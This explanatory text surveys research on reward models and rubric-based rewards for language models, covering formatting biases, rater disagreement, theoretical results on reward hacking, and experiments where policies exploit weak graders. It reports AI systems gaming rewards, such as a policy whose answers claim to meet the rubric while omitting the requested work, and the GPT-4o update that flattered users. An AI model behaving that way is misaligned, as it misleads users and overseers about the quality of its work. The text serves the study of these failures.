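In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of answers that were identical except for one piece of formatting. An unbiased judge would choose each version half the time. The table shows how often four judges chose the version with the formatting.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
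| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

All four favored bold text but differed greatly on emojis, so they can't all accurately reflect the same human preferences. In people's own votes on Chatbot Arena, winning answers more often contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4 favored these features more strongly, and it also favored emojis and links, which people did not. The human evidence is only a correlation, and stronger models may both write better answers and use more bold text.

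Very little data is enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues started with a reward model that chose responses with lists 51% of the time. After they added pairs that differed only in the use of a list, amounting to 0.7% of the training data, it chose lists 77.5% of the time. The same share of bold examples raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Policies tuned with DPO on preference labels from the biased models then used more bold and more lists. Formatting is easier to change than content, so training tends to change it first.

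Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for biases nobody had thought to test. They used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary, up to 256,000, as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top and violent words and slurs at the bottom. Another, from the same developer, ranked "freedom" first and fragments of computer code near the bottom. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, so the models learned to give low scores to the words themselves.

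They then compared the models' rankings with those from a website where more than 12,000 people had ranked about 7,500 things, people and concepts. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the models' rankings matched the human ranking at 0.29 on average and one another at 0.55. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank across the models was 320th. "Black people" ranked about 200th with the site's users and about 6,600th with the models. The site's users are not a representative sample, and reward models usually score full answers rather than one-word replies, but two well-regarded reward models can evidently reward quite different things.

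One result favours the learned rewards, which scored negative words higher when the question changed to "the worst thing ever". A sum of word ratings like VADER gives "awful" the same low value whatever the question is. But a search for longer high-scoring replies to "What is the best thing ever?" found strings ending in "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", resembling the gibberish that the Amazon classifier had scored highly.

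### Removing one shortcut at a time

These problems appear to persist. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models also favour or penalise the style of particular language models. The correlations average only about 0.1, but every reward model tested had some correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, whether positive or negative. Its explanation is that the training data contains a lot of text from a few model families.

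A benchmark called RM-Bench sets substance against style. In its hard pairs, the correct answer is plain and the wrong one has the more elaborate presentation. Many reward models do little better than chance on these, according to *SteerRM* (2026). *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes an attempt to repair one by changing the weight of its training examples:

| Reward model | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs |
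|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| After | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% |

The original model scored 42%, which is worse than chance, so style was outweighing content. The repair raised accuracy on the hard pairs but lowered it slightly more on the easy ones, and the average over all three columns fell from 66.5% to 65.7%. The repaired model relied less on style but was no better at recognising correct answers.

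*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one shortcut may also just push training towards another, because reward models usually rely on several surface features at once, each weakly related to quality. If a policy can no longer gain reward from length, it can gain it from headings or flattery instead.

Some of the tests, like the models, can favor surface features over correctness. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a widely used set of preferred and rejected answers, for surface features that separate the two. Markdown headers separated them on factual questions, and a teacherly opening line did on mathematics. A reward model could therefore score well on those parts without checking whether the answers are correct. On prompts that demand precise instruction-following, none of the 95 features tested separated preferred answers from rejected ones.

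### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

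A thumbs-up is about as holistic as a single click can be, because a real user is judging a whole answer to their own question. But the user judges it on the spot, and someone told that a bad plan is brilliant may click the button gladly and regret it a month later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The ratings were only part of the cause. OpenAI had made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial alone, but the company initially judged that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback likely contributed, but it published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

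The measurements before release looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. Both groups were giving human judgements, but the testers had spent a long time with the model and had a description of how it should behave, while the users had mostly reacted to one answer at a time.

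### A difference in kind or in degree

The role-reversal test is good evidence that learned rewards differ from toy ones in kind. The labellers noticed who did what to whom, and the reward model learned to detect it from their choices, without anyone writing a rule for it. If people begin to care about something else, new labels can teach the model that too, whereas a word counter can only count words. Similarly, the human-trained reward in the sentiment experiment had learned what happiness looks like in fiction, and it beat the Amazon classifier 77% to 23%.

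The opposing view is that what a reward model could learn matters less than what a policy learns when trained against it. Once length was balanced, the WebGPT reward model was barely better than chance. Other reward models score the bold version of the same answer higher more than nine times out of ten. On this view, a reward model is a combination of toy rewards with unknown weights.

The two views describe different conditions. The role-reversal result comes from ordinary summaries, which the reward model judged nearly as well as a person. The failures are worst when a text's surface features conflict with its substance, and training pushes a policy towards those cases. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, even Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

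The comparison with ROUGE is the most direct evidence on whether learned rewards do better in practice. Optimising either reward eventually made summaries worse, but the learned reward allowed more improvement first. A learned reward can represent kinds of things that a toy reward cannot. It still seems open to reward hacking, though less so than a toy reward, and how much less depends on how carefully the data was labelled.

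### When raters disagree

Another objection is that there may be no single human judgement for a reward to capture. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that disagreement between raters is often more than noise, because requests can be ambiguous and people's values differ. Combining the labels then determines whose reading the model learns.

The arithmetic of RLHF makes this worse. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether everyone leans slightly towards A or two camps hold firm and opposite views. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy at β = 1 chooses A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the power of ten, or about 58 to 1, so the policy chooses A about 98% of the time.

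*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends keeping each rater's labels separate so that a reward model can learn how divided people are. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward function with a collection of them, fitted so that the share that score A higher matches the share of people who prefer A. To represent the 60% in the example, three out of five reward functions would score A higher. In the paper's tests, the collections matched the split in people's choices more closely than the best possible single fixed reward could.

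*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the harder problem that some raters may have no preference and pick something only because the task requires a choice. A personal reward model for such a rater would learn an arbitrary choice as if it were a preference. When two of Ziegler and colleagues' labellers chose different continuations as the happiest, it was impossible to tell from the labels alone whether the two people read the scene differently, wanted different things or didn't care.

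These doubts apply mostly to choices between two passable answers. Hosking and colleagues checked that raters were paying attention by including responses that the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored these lower than the genuine responses more than 97% of the time. Many of the misplaced responses would have scored just as well on sentiment or word count.

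## Whether many simple checks can add up to an overall judgement

Asking twenty questions about a response might capture much more of what a reader cares about than counting its words, which misses nearly all of it. Several research groups have built rewards by splitting the overall judgement into small questions, having a program or a language model answer each one, and combining the answers into a single number. Such a reward is easier to inspect than a learned reward model because anyone can read the questions and see which ones a response failed.

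### Writing, grading and combining the items

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, still used people's choices as the target but limited what the reward could use to predict them. They wrote 13 questions about a response, on matters such as factuality, readability and repetition, and had a language model answer each with a number. The response's length was a fourteenth feature. They then fitted the weights w that best predicted which of two responses people had chosen:

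P(A preferred to B) = σ( w₁ · (f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + … + w₁₄ · (f₁₄(A) − f₁₄(B)) )

Here f₁ to f₁₄ are the feature scores. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum as the reward.

With only 14 weights, the model can fit few quirks in the data. When Go and colleagues fitted two such models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, their scores were much more similar than those of two standard reward models. They also drew 16 responses from a small language model, picked the one with the highest score, and had Claude 2, rather than human judges, compare it with a random response from the same 16. On conversations with an assistant, the picked response won 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a standard reward model built on the same 3-billion-parameter network. Using GPT-3.5 to score the features raised the 74% to 81%. On forum questions, the 14-weight model built on the 3-billion-parameter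 network won 58% of the time and the standard model 56%, a difference well within the error.

One of the 13 questions was how helpful the response is, which is close to asking for an overall verdict. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the helpfulness feature got the largest weight. The success may therefore come partly from a language model making a holistic judgement, not only from adding up simple ones.

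*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, applied the same approach to the narrower problem of how a chatbot should respond to unsafe requests. The researchers wrote true-or-false statements, such as "Response contains a short apology", and a language model estimated the probability that each was true. The reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities plus the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

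Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses of deliberately different quality to each prompt, then fitted the weights automatically so that the total reward ranked the responses as the rules required. For a request the model should refuse, a polite refusal had to rank first, a judgemental one lower, and a response with forbidden content last. The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grader's prompts.

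They then rated the trained models' responses without knowing which model had written them:

| Training data or reward | No unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With the rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is a kind of average that drops sharply if either percentage is low. Training on human labels made the model safe but overcautious, and training with the rules gave a better balance. But the raters were members of the team and knew the policy the rules expressed, so their ratings are good evidence that the model learned the policy but weaker evidence that users would like its answers.

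These two lists of questions are each used for many prompts. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) instead describes a way to automatically write a separate checklist for each of 130,000 instructions. Language models grade responses on each item, helped by a small program when code can check the item, and the grades are used to rank responses for preference training. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores on three benchmarks by 5% to 7% in relative terms, while other kinds of AI feedback gave mixed results.

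A rubric is a checklist with weights, and it can include faults as well as merits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula, for a design that builds partly on 2025 work by Gunjal and colleagues:

R = (weight of merits present + weight of faults absent) / total weight

A language model reads the response and answers yes or no for each rubric item. In the training data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, software had generated the rubrics from reference answers. Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Both sets of rubrics come with weights, whereas Go and colleagues estimated their weights from people's choices.

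### Code for counting, a model for the rest

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that code was better than a language model at checking constraints on length, format or keywords, but worse at checking those on style or content. The test used pairs of responses in which one broke a constraint. For length, format or keywords, code identified the better response 61% of the time and the language model 32%. For style or content, code did so 13% of the time and the model 48%.

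Their reward, VerIF, therefore uses both. Code gives the response 1 if it meets every constraint that code can check, and 0 otherwise. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, does the same for the remaining constraints. The reward is the average of the two scores. Peng and colleagues took a version of Tülu 3 that had only been through supervised fine-tuning and trained it with this reward on about 22,000 instructions. They then repeated the training with parts of the reward removed. The table shows scores on three instruction-following benchmarks.

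| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63% |
| Code and judge (VerIF) | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72% |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70% |
| Judge for style and content only | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73% |
| Code only | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59% |

Removing the judge did more harm than removing the code checks. With code checks alone, the CFBench score fell below its starting point, probably because about 78% of the constraints in the training data needed a judge, so the reward didn't cover most of them. Without the code checks, the score was one point higher than with both parts, though the difference may just be noise. Peng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that removing either part hurts performance.

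Replacing the judge, QwQ-32B, with a larger model that doesn't write out its reasoning lowered the IFEval score from 84.5% to 76.9%.

VerIF raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 7.9% to 22.0%, whereas training on code checks alone lowered the win rate in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment. But the model in that experiment had already been through DPO and started with a much higher win rate. Peng and colleagues also trained a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, and its win rate fell from 16.6% to 15.5%.

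The source of the constraints may also have helped. Peng and colleagues had a language model describe constraints that an existing good answer already met, rather than attaching constraints at random. A response that satisfies them all therefore probably resembles a real answer.

### Sums and vetoes

People don't always add up merits. Suppose someone asks for a dinner recipe for six and mentions that one guest has a severe peanut allergy. This invented checklist has five items of equal weight:

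| Item | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Serves six | Yes | Yes |
| Gives quantities | Yes | Yes |
| Takes under an hour | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a side dish | No | Yes |
| Contains no peanuts | Yes | No |
| *Score* | *4 out of 5* | *4 out of 5* |

The two recipes score the same, but any host would reject recipe B. The other recipe's missing side dish is a small flaw, while the peanuts in recipe B make everything else about it irrelevant.

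Different weights can correct the ranking. If the peanut item counts for 5 points and the other four items for 1 each, every recipe without peanuts scores at least 5 out of 9 and every recipe with them scores at most 4. A weighted sum can therefore work as a veto if one item outweighs all the ordinary items combined.

Weights fitted to people's choices can be much smaller than that. In one example from Go and colleagues, a response about the *Mona Lisa* says that "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted it in the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 scored it 0.86 for helpfulness, 1.90 for detail and 0.28 for factuality, on scales where the average response gets 0. With the fitted weights of 0.246, 0.235 and 0.187, these three features, the most important ones, add up to 0.71. A correct response scores higher, at 1.23, but the false one is still well above average. Part of the problem is that GPT-3.5 rated the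 false response as slightly more factual than average, even though the painter it names is invented.

A more direct solution is a gate, which multiplies the rest of the score by 1 if the response passes a vital check and by 0 if it fails. With a gate for peanuts, recipe A gets 3 out of 4 and recipe B gets 0. Several published rewards use similar methods. Pyatkin and colleagues gave credit for good writing only to responses that passed a check, and CALIF gives no reward to responses that are too predictable. Mu and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of several statements to estimate whether a refusal was ideal, so one serious fault makes the estimate low even if the rest is good. VerIF scores each half as all-or-nothing but then averages the two, so a response that ignores the requested style can still earn 0.5. Peng and colleagues mention multiplying the halves as an alternative.

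Gates make the grader's mistakes more harmful. If a rubric has five gates and each wrongly rejects 5% of good responses, about 23% of good responses will get no reward, assuming the errors are independent. A gate that searches for the word "peanut" would reject a recipe labelled "peanut-free" and accept one made with satay sauce. If every response sampled for a prompt fails the gate, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

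A gate also applies to one response at a time, while training maximises the average score. Suppose one policy always writes safe recipes but forgets the side dish, scoring 0.75 each time. Another writes perfect recipes nine times in ten and includes peanuts the tenth time. The gate gives the recipe with peanuts zero, but the second policy still averages 0.9, so training favours it. To reverse this, a recipe with peanuts would have to score below −1.5. The right penalty depends on how often the policy fails, and someone has to decide how many missing side dishes are as bad as one allergic reaction.

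Context is harder to build into a checklist. The peanut item belongs on the list only because the host mentioned the allergy, and it would be absurd in a request for a peanut brittle recipe. Mu and colleagues dealt with this by using different rules for different kinds of request, since only some requests should be refused. A checklist written for each prompt can go further, if its author notices what matters. But no gate can catch a flaw that isn't on the list, such as an instruction to serve the chicken pink in the middle.

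### Qualities missing from the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied mathematically what happens to valued things that a reward leaves out. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes. A person always prefers more of each, but the reward depends on only some of them. The attributes share limited resources, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that increases with every attribute. An optimiser then maximises the reward within this limit.

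They prove that optimising any reward that omits some of the attributes a person values will eventually push the person's overall value, U, below any chosen level u, if two conditions hold. The first is that the set of possible states (those with C(s) ≤ 0) where U(s) ≥ u is compact for every u. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The first condition is also necessary, so where it fails, some incomplete rewards don't have this effect.

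Their example is a website that recommends content and is rewarded for advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not for diversity or the community's well-being. Overall value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The starting values below are invented.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
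| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, while overall value rises and then falls, much like the curves Gao and colleagues measured with their gold reward model. The loss is limited in this version because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. It can be unlimited, as in the theorem, only if an omitted attribute can keep falling.

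Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model applies only partly to language models. The qualities of a response do compete for space when its length is limited, since words used for disclaimers can't be used for explanation. But a weak language model may improve several qualities at once before it has to trade them off. Training also rarely reaches the maximum reward, particularly with a KL penalty or early stopping. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the omitted attributes fixed, or having a person regularly revise the reward to cover whatever matters most at that point. The KL penalty can be seen as a crude version of the first remedy.

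In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when a simplified reward is completely safe. They call two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other. The invented example below uses a pass-or-fail reward that passes only excellent responses.

| Response | True reward | Simplified reward |
|---|---|---|
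| Excellent | 3 | 1 |
| Fair | 2 | 0 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 |

Raising the simplified reward can lower the true one, even though the simplified reward never ranks a worse response above a better one. A policy that always gives the fair response averages 2 on the true reward and 0 on the simplified one. A policy that gives the excellent response half the time and the useless one otherwise averages 1.5 on the true reward and 0.5 on the simplified one.

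Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable when all policies are allowed, including ones that choose at random. Two rewards can then avoid such conflicts only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Useful simplifications exist if only a finite set of policies is considered. In the example, the pass-or-fail reward is safe if each policy must always give the same response, but language models choose their responses at random.

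Leaving items out of a checklist is risky even without randomness. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of them is safe, but if it is rewarded for only one, cleaning that room scores higher than cleaning the other two, even though two clean rooms are better than one. Roughly, the omitted items together must not matter more than any single item on the list, and few checklists for an essay or a medical answer could meet that standard.

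Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a conflict between any two policies, even if training is unlikely to lead from one to the other, and they caution that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety but doesn't show how much damage a given rubric will do.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a bolder claim, that some hacking is inevitable with any evaluation of limited scope. They borrow a model from economics in which a worker with limited effort neglects tasks that the employer can't measure. A response has N qualities, and the evaluation covers K of them, fewer than N. Effort on each quality has diminishing returns. The policy behaves as if quality i had this weight:

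- λ · rᵢ + (1 − λ) · wᵢ if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ) · wᵢ if it doesn't

Here wᵢ is the quality's true importance, rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. The omitted qualities lose the most weight relative to their importance, so they get too little effort and the result is worse than the ideal.

The proof doesn't show that the loss is large. In a simple example, two qualities are equally important but only one is evaluated, each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it, and all the weights w and r are 1. If λ is 0.5, the policy puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated quality instead of 50%, but the total value is only 5% below the ideal. If λ is 0.9, that share rises to 99% and the loss is 23%. The loss is also measured against a perfect allocation of effort, so a policy could suffer from this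 kind of hacking and still be much better than before training.

Wang and Huang's answer to one objection is weak because a single score can depend on many qualities. A critic might object that a holistic evaluator, such as a model that reads the whole response, covers every quality at once. They reply that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, so it covers only one dimension of quality. But in their own model, a single score that weighted all N qualities by their true importance would lead to the ideal allocation. Each quality only has to affect the score by the right amount. The argument is therefore more convincing for written checklists, which nearly always omit something, than for evaluation in general. The paper contains no experiments.

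### Policies that learn to satisfy the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens in practice by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using a language model to grade responses against rubrics. In some runs the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, and in others it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies regraded the responses with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

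With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of the policy's newly credited items that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong grader. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak grader about as much.

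The graders made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave credit when a response met only part of an item, inferred a point that the response never stated, or accepted something on the same topic in place of the specific claim. Both graders made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

A better grader can't fix a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model before and after training with the strong grader. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

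| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing all the ways an answer could mislead is much harder than listing what it should mention. The policy's responses became nearly three times as long and made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is only a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on rubrics with a different balance.

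The instructions for judging without a rubric also had the opposite bias. They told the panel to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. That is a reasonable way to judge medical advice, but it is also a kind of rule, and it probably widened the gap. Each setting had only one training run.

Policies can also produce responses that simply claim success. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose responses increasingly included statements that they met the rubric, even though the derivation or explanation the user had asked for was missing. By step 600, all eight responses got full marks on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, only other reward terms, such as a length penalty, could still affect the update.

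Researchers have proposed several defences. The grader in *OPD Before RL* can be told to quote the text that supports each item, so that an unsupported claim gets no credit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at every step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its responses to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins, and is the only one of the three that could add an item the rubric's author forgot.

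### Agreement with people

Most of these studies use language models as judges, so there is less evidence about human preferences. The checklist study reports that its scores agree with people's choices about as well as many learned reward models do. This result is respectable but, like all such comparisons, limited, because the responses people judged had not been optimised against the checklist.

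In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, medical and scientific experts marked whether responses met individual rubric items. The panel members scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, and GPT-4o-mini scored only slightly lower on the medical items, at 76. Someone choosing a grader from those figures might well have picked GPT-4o-mini because it was cheaper, but the policy trained against it exploited it heavily.

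Agreement on items is also weak evidence of agreement on whole answers. The panel's verdicts with and without the rubric matched on only 27.8% of prompts, even though the same three models gave both. The study's experts marked items one at a time, and nobody asked them which of two complete answers they would rather give a patient.
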